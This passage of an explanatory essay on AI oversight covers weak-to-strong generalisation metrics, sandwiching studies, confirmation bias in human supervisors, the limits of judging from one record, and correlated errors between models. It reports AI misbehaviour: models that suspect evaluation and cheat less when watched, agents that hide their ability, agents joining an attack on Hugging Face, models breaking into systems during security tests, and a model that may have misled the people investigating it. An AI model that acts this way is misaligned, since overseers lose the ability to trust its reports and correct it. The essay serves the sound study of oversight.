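Part of the excess over 100% was noise, since the harder test had only 500 problems, each worth 0.2 points. When Shi and colleagues scored the DeepSeek students on 5,000 problems, the PGR of 126.8% fell to 107.2%, and another student's fell from 119.5% to 98.5%. The supervisor's lower score on the larger test, which they give as the reason for the drop, accounts for only 4 or 5 of the roughly 20 points. The rest came from lower student scores and a higher ceiling. Some students still beat the ceiling on the larger test, one with a PGR of 111%.

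So the ceiling can depend on how the model is trained on ground truth. In an extreme case from Shi and colleagues, the ceiling was 80.4% when the training solutions included step-by-step reasoning, but only 30.9% when they gave just the final answers. Burns and colleagues found a milder case in reward modelling, where extra training on the text of conversations raised both the ceiling and the student's score. They recalculated PGR with the higher ceiling, because the old one would have exaggerated the benefit.

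A better training recipe can therefore lower PGR without making supervision worse. Suppose a supervisor scores 60%, its student 85% and the ceiling is 90%, so PGR is 0.83. If a better way to train on ground truth raises the ceiling to 95%, PGR falls to 0.71, although the supervisor and student are unchanged.

Chen and colleagues avoid a moving ceiling by using the highest possible score on the test. They had agents reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and giving in to users' mistaken beliefs, and measured

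headroom closed = (trained model's score − untrained model's score) / (perfect score − untrained model's score).

The perfect score is the same for every generation. The best methods also kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had used, which is more encouraging than the test on Sonnet 4. But the formula for headroom closed doesn't include a supervisor's score, so it cannot show how far a model has moved beyond its supervisor. A model may also be unable to reach a perfect score, for example because some of the test's answers are wrong.

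### PGR needs answers that nobody may have

All three scores in the PGR formula come from a test with known answers, and training the strong ceiling model also requires known answers. When a model does work that no person can evaluate, none of these scores can be computed. Developers would lose the measurement when they most needed to know whether weak supervision was working.

Researchers could keep measuring PGR on tasks with known answers, such as mathematics problems and code with reliable tests, but good results there might not apply to harder judgments. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that nobody can directly measure how well training generalises to a task if nobody can evaluate performance on it. They say that, for now, researchers can reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than people.

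Anthropic's two experiments illustrate the difference. Wen and colleagues chose weak-to-strong supervision because a computer can score the result, whereas Chen and colleagues list scalable oversight among the tasks that are hard to supervise. Both are right, because only the simulated problem has an answer key.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to get answers for harder tasks. Researchers could use tasks that experts can judge but non-experts cannot, as in sandwiching. They could also use research that finished after a model's training data ends, for example by having the model predict which of several experiments would succeed and comparing its predictions with the results. The second method would extend PGR to questions that no supervisor could have answered at the time, but only if later events settle them. It would be little use for finding out whether a model will turn on its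 developers once it can get away with it, because the answer would come too late.

Evaluators without an answer key can still check whether a student gives consistent answers to related questions, as Burns and colleagues suggest. Failing this check would be a bad sign, but passing it is weaker evidence because a model can be consistently wrong or misleading.

The best defence of PGR is that it is practical to measure. As Burns and colleagues point out, researchers can measure it with any pair of models on any task that has known answers, without recruiting people or waiting for them. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, an hour of an agent's research, including computing, cost about $22. The code and data are public, so other researchers can repeat the work. Agents can improve a method quickly when a computer scores each attempt. Anthropic hopes that researchers could eventually use methods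 that work across many subjects to train agents to judge work that has no clear score.

This is a good reason to use PGR to compare training methods on the same two models, where both methods have the same gap and ceiling, but a weaker reason to use it to compare model generations. Researchers can reduce the problem by publishing the three scores behind each PGR, which they already have, so that readers can calculate the shortfall and check whether the gap was too small to trust.

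Measuring PGR takes few resources, largely because a small model replaces the human supervisor. To check whether this substitution is fair, Burns and colleagues propose having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise today's strongest models and seeing whether the results are similar to those from a small supervisor model.

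## What do experiments with human supervisors show?

Researchers who experiment with human supervisors don't have to assume that a small model makes the same mistakes as a person. But to learn whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do, the researchers need someone who can tell whether the supervision succeeded.

### A model between two groups of people

Cotra (2021) proposed a design known as *sandwiching* in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people (the non-experts) and less capable than another (the experts). The non-experts try to get the model to do the task well without help from the experts, who only score the result at the end. The non-experts are in the position everyone will be in with a superhuman model, except that the experts can still tell them when they went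 wrong.

Cotra's main example was health advice. GPT-3 was trained on far more text about illness than the average person who answers questions online has read, but when people asked it for advice, it tended to write like a random internet user. The question was whether people with no medical training could get it to give the best advice it could. Cotra also suggested having people who can't code train a coding model, and people who speak only English or only French train a translator.

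In these examples, researchers would first train the model on experts' feedback, and the non-experts would then try to match the result. The expert-trained model plays the same role as the strong ceiling in performance gap recovered (PGR), so a full sandwiching experiment is much like a weak-to-strong experiment with a human as the weak supervisor.

The task has to be one that no simple program can score. Cotra rules out Go because a program can use the rules to determine who won, and a model can learn from that alone. The non-experts also have to work without anything the experts have written, since a medical textbook, for example, would give them access to expert judgment.

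Bowman and colleagues describe the research as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep correcting the model until they are convinced that it does the task well. In the outer loop, the experts check whether the non-experts were right, and the researchers improve the method and try again. They want a method that works in the inner loop the first time, because with a superhuman model there would be no outer loop.

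### The first trial

Bowman and colleagues tried a simpler version in 2022. Participants could chat with the model, an Anthropic chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, but could not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. Ten people took part, five on each of two multiple-choice tests. Each answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it.

One test, MMLU, consists mostly of practice exam questions, many of which need specialised knowledge. The other, QuALITY, consists of questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes, although a story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

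| | MMLU | QuALITY, five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people's combined answers, with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did about 10 points better than the model alone, and much better than they did by themselves. They learned to ask for particular facts before asking the whole question, and to restart the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself. On the stories, they asked for quotes they could find in the text.

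The "experts" in the last row did not take part in the experiments. The MMLU figure is an estimate of how well a committee of specialists might do. The QuALITY figure comes from people who had no time limit, so the gap on that test is mainly a shortage of time. MMLU is the better test of a capability gap, because someone who knows no medicine cannot check a medical claim however long they have.

The sample was very small. On each test, Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant who had beaten the model without help, scoring 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY. Including them would have raised the unassisted averages to about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY. The design justifies excluding them, because it requires the model to be more capable than the non-experts, but they were also the people the model was least likely to help. With 100 questions, a score near 75% can have a standard error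 of about 4 points, so participants who used the model probably did beat it, but the size of their lead is uncertain.

Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which let them learn how much to trust the model. Nobody supervising a superhuman model would have this feedback. The feedback doesn't seem to have mattered much, since accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

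Their overconfidence is more worrying. With the model's help, their average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%. On 84 MMLU questions, the group's combined answer had the highest possible confidence, 99%, but was right on only 81% of them.

### How much of the gap did the model's help recover?

We can express these results as a share of the distance between unassisted people and experts:

share recovered = (people with the model − people alone) / (experts − people alone)

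On MMLU this is 18.2/32.8, or 0.55. On QuALITY it is 28.2/44.9, or 0.63.

The formula looks like PGR, but here the top score comes from people, and nobody trained the model on the participants' answers. The result shows how good the supervisors' labels could be, but not how much a model would learn from them.

The share of the gap recovered also includes gains from copying the model's answers. Someone who accepted all of them would have scored 65.6% on MMLU and recovered a quarter of the gap without judging anything. To measure what people add, we can use the model's score as the baseline instead.

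| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the gap between people and experts recovered with the model's help | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Share that people would recover by copying the model | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Share of the distance from the model to the experts that people added | 0.40 | 0.37 |

The difference matters if anyone repeats the experiment with newer models. If a model scored 85% on MMLU, people who copied all of its answers would recover 0.85 of the gap. That share would be higher than in 2022, even though these people did nothing to supervise the model.

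### Two studies in which people did not beat the model

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two larger studies on law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language), topics few participants knew anything about. Every question had two possible answers. The researchers chose questions so that the AI's own answer was right 75% of the time, and told participants only that it was right most of the time.

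In the first study, 192 people recruited online read a list of the tactics that Bowman and colleagues' participants had found useful, then each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. They got 55% right alone and 71% after talking to the model, significantly worse than the model's own 75%. By the formula above, with perfect answers as the top score, they recovered 0.36 of the gap, while copying the model would have recovered 0.44.

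Half of these participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but in an exploratory analysis they did better on the questions the model had got wrong, where a supervisor is most useful.

Some participants did show real judging ability. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 40, people had caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the answer by rephrasing their questions. In another 20, the model had switched to supporting the right answer. Catching contradictions is useful, but it would not work against a model that is consistently wrong or one that lies competently.

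The second study gave people much better conditions. Each of its 106 freelancers answered 48 questions over several weeks, for at least $840. For each question, they read an answer written by GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

Participants with the list got 73% right and those without it got 74%. They could again have scored 75% by accepting every answer, so their research did not improve overall accuracy. The list may have been poor, because experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to help.

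Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. A wrong answer usually contains many true details, and each one that people confirmed may have increased their trust in the conclusion. Participants who earned an extra $15 for every correct answer also became more confident in wrong answers after doing research.

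Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two of them, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 people in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to prove much, and the researchers did not assign them at random, but the pattern is what we would expect if GPT-4's answers pulled everyone's scores towards GPT-4's own accuracy, raising the scores of weak supervisors and lowering those of strong ones.

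Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which people using an oversight method outperformed people who only read a modern frontier model's answer and argument. Many debate experiments use a comparison that is easier to beat, in which a single adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, so people gain nothing by trusting the adviser. It is harder to improve on the answers of a real model that is usually right.

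### Why the benefit may shrink as models improve

People beat the model in 2022 but not in the later studies. To find out why, Recchia and colleagues went back to the original data and found that, on MMLU, participants sent fewer messages before a right answer (4.5 on average) than before a wrong one (5.6). In a second set of data from the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If clever questioning had produced the gains, we might expect right answers to come from longer conversations.

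Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. Conversation length does not prove this, because a hard question could both prolong the conversation and make a wrong answer more likely. But simple arithmetic shows that this strategy could have produced the whole gain.

On a four-choice test, someone who knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 on average, so a score of 57.2% implies that *k* is about 0.43. Suppose this person answers the questions they know and copies a model that is right 65.6% of the time on the others. Without having to judge whether any of the model's answers are good, they would have an expected score of 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.656, or about 80%, which is higher than the 75.4% that people actually achieved.

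If the model is right at a rate *m* on all kinds of question, the person's lead over it is

*k* × (1 − *m*).

The person contributes only where they know something that the model gets wrong. As models improve, there are fewer such questions.

| Model's accuracy | Person and model together | Person's lead over the model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 65.6% | 80.4% | 14.8 |
| 80% | 88.6% | 8.6 |
| 90% | 94.3% | 4.3 |
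| 99% | 99.4% | 0.4 |

The supervisor knows exactly as much in the last row as in the first. Someone who tracked only the combined score would see steady improvement and miss that the supervisor's contribution was disappearing. In practice, supervisors do worse than the table shows, because they are sometimes sure of something false and overrule a model that was right.

This reanalysis is the closest existing evidence on how a sandwiching result changes from one generation of models to the next. The evidence is indirect, because the prediction for better models is based on a possible explanation of one result. We cannot treat the 2022 and 2025 studies as a series, because they used different questions, participants and models.

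The pattern did not appear on QuALITY, where conversations before right and wrong answers were equally long. There, the model found a passage, and participants checked that it existed and meant what the model claimed. This approach could keep working with better models, at least for questions that a quotation can settle, because it doesn't require participants to know anything the model doesn't. Participants found the model less reliable on questions of interpretation, such as what message a story was meant to convey.

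### When do people improve on a more accurate AI?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that compared people, AI, and the two together in medicine, law and other fields. It measured differences in standard deviations to compare tests with different scales. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

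The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI did, the combination performed 0.54 worse than the AI alone. Two tasks from one study that used the same kind of AI advice and the same group of recruits show this contrast.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
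| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. For example, people who can barely tell a fake review from a real one also can't tell when the AI is wrong. This is discouraging for scalable oversight, which is needed when the AI is more capable than its supervisor. It also fits the results from Recchia and colleagues, whose participants scored 55% while the model scored 75%.

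The participants were in a similar position to people who supervise an AI in order to train it, although they weren't training it themselves. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's advice. The comparison is slightly biased against the combinations, because chance affects both separate scores and always choosing the higher one tends to overstate how good the better party is.

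Most of those experiments predate modern chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. By October 2026, they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 worse than the better of people alone or AI alone.

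So the loss has persisted with newer AI, but it may not have grown, because the uncertainty ranges around 0.23 and 0.35 overlap and the two analyses cover different tasks. The newer analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to lag behind the latest models, and researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work.

In the newer studies, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. Having them answer separately and then combining their answers also works. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which mixed groups of doctors and AI models outperformed groups of only doctors or only models. Doctors and models make different mistakes, which partly cancel when their diagnoses are combined. A doctor who diagnoses the patient before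 seeing the AI's answer also avoids the confirmation bias that Recchia and colleagues found. But the method depends on doctors being right in some cases where the models are wrong, and the gains on MMLU may likewise have depended on people being right where the model was wrong.

### Can non-experts specify software?

A person may know things that no model can learn from books, such as what that person wants. A business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract has this advantage, because only the owner knows what the contract should achieve.

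In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) tried to use this knowledge in software development. Someone who wants a recipe-sharing website may be unable to check the code or even describe the site properly. Their system therefore asks the user questions before a coding agent starts work. It splits the project into a tree of small decisions, such as how the site should display recipes, and the user chooses between options, ranks them, or answers "don't care" or "don't know". After each decision, the system revises the remaining questions to fit the answers so far, and at the end a model writes a full list of requirements.

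Zhou and colleagues wrote requirements for 37 sites based on real ones, and treated those requirements as what the user secretly wanted. They scored the model's document by the share of the requirements it satisfied.

| Model | Coding agent, no questions | Ordinary conversation | Tree of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

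The tree did best with all three models. The study's headline improvement of 54% compares scores of 0.554 and 0.359 for Gemini, which is the largest improvement of any pair in the table. The improvement over a coding agent that asked no questions was 19% for Gemini and less than 4% for Claude. The 54% is also hard to reconcile with the separate scores for the five parts of each document, which give an improvement of 31% when averaged equally.

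The larger problem is that another AI model, DeepSeek-R1, played most of the "non-experts". It was given the user's secret requirements, and a third model did most of the scoring. A simulated user who always knows what they want may be much easier to question than a real one. Only one real non-expert used the system, on ten cases. That person's results also improved as they answered more questions, which is encouraging but tells us little about how other people would do.

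The system also doesn't help with the hardest part of supervision, because it helps people say what they want but not check whether they got it. A coding agent could receive perfect requirements and still hide a flaw in the code, and the user would be no better at finding it. The researchers did have a model build websites from some of the documents, and the share of requirements that the sites met rose from 0.338 to 0.656, according to an AI judge.

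Experiments in which people supervise current models on realistic work are still rare. In the study by Carro and colleagues, human judges read debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose between two statements. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no literature on how people could oversee large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments that automated researchers produce.

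### What happens when no expert can score the model?

Sandwiching works only while some people are more capable than the model. Once the model surpasses everyone, experts may mark an answer wrong because they don't understand it, or miss the same errors as the non-experts. Their scores would measure how closely the model's answers match expert judgment, and a method might score well by teaching the model to withhold information the experts lack.

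Cotra expected this and thought that researchers could do most of the work beforehand. She argued that if a method lets several kinds of non-expert match experts in several fields, it has no particular reason to fail when the model goes from slightly below the best experts to slightly above them. The reanalysis by Recchia and colleagues suggests a possible reason, which is that a method that relies on people knowing things the model doesn't will get weaker as the model improves through that range, and a good score will not reveal it. Cotra's argument is much stronger for methods like checking quotations, where researchers can explain why the method works and the explanation does not depend on the model's ignorance.

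Researchers can use a correct answer key to grade a model even when it scores higher than any person. They can also create problems whose answers they know in advance, for example by multiplying two large prime numbers and asking for the factors, or by planting a flaw in a program, and withhold the answers from the supervisor until the end. They can check predictions by waiting for the outcomes. Cotra suggests training one stock-picking model on the judgments of analysts with AI help and another on how prices actually moved over the following year, then comparing the two. Cotra does not want to depend on outcomes forever, because a sufficiently capable AI could tamper with the instruments that record them.

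Mathematical proofs would let researchers test supervisors even on theorems far beyond any mathematician's ability. A model could write each proof both in ordinary language and in a form that a computer can check. The supervisor would read only the ordinary version and decide whether to accept it, and that decision would be scored against the computer's result. But someone would have to make sure that both versions make the same argument, and learning to judge proofs may not make people better at judging other work, such as business plans.

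Researchers can also weaken the supervisor instead of finding a better expert. The five-minute limit on QuALITY did this, since the same people with more time could supply the reference score. Hiding information has a similar effect, for example when the model reads a whole research paper and its supervisor sees only the abstract. Researchers can tighten such limits as models improve, which keeps the model's ability between that of restricted and unrestricted people for longer. The method stops working when the model surpasses people who have no limits. A rushed expert may also make different mistakes from someone who lacks the knowledge.

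Partial knowledge may be enough to supervise tasks that span several fields. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates a model's accuracy from the judgments of experts who can only say that a particular answer is wrong. For instance, a heart specialist might not know what illness a patient has but be sure that it isn't heart disease.

Suppose each question has four possible answers, and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. When the model is wrong, the expert has ruled out its answer a third of the time. So if experts rule out the model's answer on 5% of questions, the model is wrong on about 15%. The experts don't need to know any of the correct answers, but they have to be right about what they rule out. The estimate will also be too low if they tend to rule out obviously wrong answers that a good model would never choose.

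Cotra also suggests giving both ordinary people and experts the best available AI assistance. If the model trained by ordinary people then behaves like the one trained by experts, expertise no longer limits the supervision. But the two models would also behave alike if both groups had just believed their assistants.

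## When does oversight fail for reasons other than the gap?

If supervisors miss faults because the capability gap is too wide, a more capable supervisor should miss fewer, but sometimes greater capability would make no difference. Suppose the manager who approves billing changes sees the agent's summary of each change but never the code. A brilliant programmer in the same job would miss the same faults, because a false summary can have exactly the same wording as an honest one.

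### What a single record can show

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, calculates how well any supervisor could do from a single record, such as the transcript of one run. The measure is *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the share of faulty runs the supervisor rejects and the share of sound runs it approves. Guessing scores 50%. For every supervisor,

balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2.

TV stands for *total variation distance*, which measures how much the records of faulty runs differ from those of sound runs. It is 0 if both kinds of run produce the same records equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same record. Suppose the billing software's log shows a warning after 40% of faulty runs and 10% of sound ones, and the logs are otherwise identical. TV is then 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so nobody can score above 65%. The manager scores 65% by rejecting every run with a warning, which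 catches 40% of the faulty runs and approves 90% of the sound ones.

Any supervisor, however it reasons, approves some set of records and rejects the rest. Its balanced accuracy is 1/2 plus half the difference between the rates at which it approves sound runs and faulty runs. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference that any set of approved records can achieve, so balanced accuracy can't exceed 1/2 + TV/2. The proof doesn't depend on the supervisor's capability, so this limit is the same for a person, a small model and a superintelligence.

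Some faults can't be detected from a single record because they consist of a difference between two runs. A sycophantic model, for example, agrees with whatever the user believes. When the user is right, an honest model agrees too, and the two conversations look the same. To tell the models apart, someone has to ask again while expressing the opposite opinion. Xu had seven models judge conversations like this, and they scored 49.6% from a single conversation. With the second conversation and a rule for comparing the two, they averaged 83.9%, although individual models ranged from 50% to 100%.

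### Failing to use the evidence

A supervisor can also score below the limit. Xu divides the shortfall from perfect accuracy into three parts, using a quantity, TV*, that counts only the differences the supervisor knows enough to recognise.

| Part | Size | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible | 1/2 − TV/2 | The record does not contain the evidence |
| Knowledge | (TV − TV*)/2 | The supervisor does not know what the evidence means |
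| Utilisation | 1/2 + TV*/2 − balanced accuracy | The supervisor knows enough but does not use the evidence |

For example, suppose TV is 0.6 and TV* is 0.4. The highest possible score is 80% given the record, and 70% given the supervisor's knowledge. If the supervisor scores 62%, it falls 38 points short of perfect, of which 20 are irreducible, 10 come from missing knowledge, and 8 come from using its existing knowledge poorly.

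We would expect a more capable supervisor to make better use of the evidence, although it cannot reduce the irreducible part. Xu tested this on nine models, from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model read short exchanges between a customer and an assistant and judged whether the assistant had broken a privacy rule. Xu generated the exchanges so that TV was fixed exactly. In the easiest version, TV was 1 and ordinary knowledge was enough to get every verdict right, so any wrong verdict was a failure of utilisation.

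A 20-line program scored 100% on that version. The models averaged 60.9%, and the best of them reached 70%. Their shortfalls had no detectable link to their general capability (rank correlation 0.15, p = 0.71), but nine models are too few to rule out a moderate link, and newer models might behave differently.

Xu then added one sentence to the instructions, telling the models what to check. Across the seven models tested both ways, the average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of the shortfall from 100%. When TV was 0, the same sentence made no difference, as the limit requires. The models could evidently make the check already but didn't do it until told to. The remaining 16 points are unexplained and might reflect capability. Since one sentence had such a large effect, wording the original instructions differently might also have changed the results.

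In a harder version of the task, where one exchange alone revealed nothing, Xu varied both the evidence and the instructions.

| What the model had besides the exchange | Without a comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.5% | 50.4% (told to imagine a second run) |
| A real second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The answer the assistant should have given | 68.2% | 100% |

Imagining the second run didn't help the models, because what they imagined matched the real run only 1.2% of the time. The real run helped much more when the models also had a rule for comparing it with the original. On this task, a weak model with the real second run and the comparison rule would beat a far stronger model without them.

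Telling the models which detail to check helps only if someone knows which detail a violation will affect. When the models compared two runs on one specified detail, they caught 99.7% of the violations that affected it but only 1.4% of those that appeared elsewhere. When told to flag any difference, they caught 90.4% of the violations that appeared elsewhere, but they also flagged 75.7% of the runs without violations, because an assistant rarely words its answer the same way twice.

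Random variation also makes it hard to detect small differences in how a model behaves in two situations. The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so a difference one tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many runs.

Comparing runs also assumes that the model does not change its behaviour because it suspects a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute warns that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Such suspicion may have a large effect on behaviour. In a small, tentative experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice found that Claude Fable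 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of one task but in only 7% when the prompt said that the task measured its behaviour.

### Supervising is a skill of its own

Gains in general ability improved supervision more in some of the oversight games than in others. Even on a single task, the model that best explains a failure may not be the one that best prevents it.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested this in the simulated back office of an online shop. Small AI agents handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock, and a supervising model watched recordings of their work. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, the supervisor could allow the action or replace it with another. It could step in only once per run, and nobody told it whether the run would end in failure.

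To check whether an intervention had worked, Canale and Soulis restored the simulation to the moment before the agent's action, replaced that action with the supervisor's, and let the original agent continue. They did this five times, then five more times with the agent's own action left in place. The supervisor's score is the difference in success rates between the two sets of runs, in percentage points, minus 5 points for each intervention. Of the 87 recorded runs, 62 were heading for failure.

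| Supervisor | Score | Needless interventions in 25 successful runs | Tokens written per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +29.1 | 2 | 5,906 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +27.5 | 3 | 8,660 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +21.7 | 1 | 1,732 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +19.7 | 8 | 1,766 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +18.1 | 3 | 1,008 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download, was statistically tied with the leader. GPT-6.1 Sol came last, although it had been one of the better models at a related task, proposing one correction after seeing the whole of a run it knew had failed. Those corrections raised the agents' success rate by 45.2 points, while its live interventions on the same 62 failures raised it by only 30.6.

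The reason seems to be timing. GPT-6.1 Sol tended to step in early and make the agent read something, such as a policy document. The agent then made the later decision by itself and could repeat its mistake. A test of knowledge would not reveal this failure of supervision, because GPT-6.1 Sol could find the mistake once it knew there was one.

The results are weaker evidence that capability doesn't matter. The two leading supervisors also reasoned at much greater length before each decision, which may explain their lead. In the test on finished runs, letting Claude Haiku 5.5 reason for longer raised its score by 15.2 points, about the same as the difference between GPT-6.1 Sol's two results. None of the five live supervisors was its developer's strongest model, so a flagship model might have beaten them all.

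### When the supervisor makes the same mistakes

Even when a supervisor is as accurate as the model it supervises, it can miss the model's errors because it makes the same mistakes. Suppose both answer yes-or-no questions with 90% accuracy, and the supervisor judges each of the model's answers by working out its own. The supervisor will catch 90% of the model's errors if their mistakes are unrelated, but none if they make exactly the same mistakes.

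Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this similarity by comparing how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their mistakes were unrelated:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that are each 90% accurate would agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions by chance, because both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 95%, their similarity is (0.95 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.72. The full measure also accounts for each model's confidence and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

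The next table shows what this means for a supervisor of the 90% accurate model. The related supervisor has a similarity of 0.72.

| Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Wrong answers it accepts | Right answers it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related to the model | 90% | 75% | 3% |
| Unrelated | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Unrelated and weaker | 80% | 20% | 20% |

The weaker, unrelated supervisor accepts far fewer wrong answers than the related one, even though its gap with the model is wider. It also rejects many more right answers, but that mistake is usually less harmful in training. A developer who picked the supervisor with the smallest gap would choose the related one.

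AI judges favour models like themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 models to more than 8,000 exam questions, without an answer key. One judge, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. The pattern was not limited to models from the same family. After allowing for accuracy, all nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

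Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even though they compared only models from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this. If the trend continues, using another company's model as a supervisor will offer less and less protection. The data cover multiple-choice questions and models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how similar current agents' mistakes are on long tasks.

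Differences between models also help in training. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, Goel and colleagues found that students gained more from a weak supervisor's labels when the two had made different mistakes before training, even after accounting for the difference in accuracy. Part of the gain came from knowledge found only in the supervisor. On questions that the supervisor got right and the strong ceiling model got wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. Differences between the models are therefore another reason why a student can beat its strong ceiling, and why two pairs with the same gap can differ in performance gap recovered.

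However, a supervisor can sometimes catch a model's mistakes even when it shares that model's weaknesses. About two-thirds of the failed runs in the back-office experiment came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which was also one of the two best supervisors. Its interventions raised the success rate on failed runs by 43.5 points. Repairing every failed run by the other agents would have accounted for at most 34 of those points, so it must have repaired some failures of its own model. Stopping to think before a refund may be enough for a model to detect a mistake it makes when handling the whole task.

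### Too much to read

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

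Nobody could have read all the transcripts in time. Even if they had averaged only a million tokens each, one person reading 250 words a minute would have needed more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and report back, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits.

The investigators did not fully trust the result. Their AI analysts missed a lot of data in one early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators tried to check samples by hand, but individual messages made little sense without context, and the analysts' reports ran to more than a thousand pages. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, supplying about 5% of the agents, and the investigators could not rule out that it had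 misled them.

The people in this case seem to have been able to judge any one transcript well enough, but they lacked time. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. A more capable model could have made up for the lack of time only if the people had been able to trust it.

Oversight can also fail when there are so many records that the supervisor never looks at some of them. Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and reported three incidents in July 2026. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic found a fourth incident when it went through them in August, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts,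 had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first filter picked out, and found nothing else as serious.

False alarms also increase with the number of transcripts. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested AI auditors on transcripts that people had already labelled. When the auditors wrongly flagged 5% of innocent transcripts, the best of them caught nearly all the cheating and about 80% of the cases in which an agent hid its true ability. If a company had a million transcripts and an agent hid its ability in 100 of them, the auditor would flag about 80 of those 100, along with about 50,000 innocent transcripts. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but not yet suitable where somebody must catch nearly every case.

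### Can the gap view absorb these failures?

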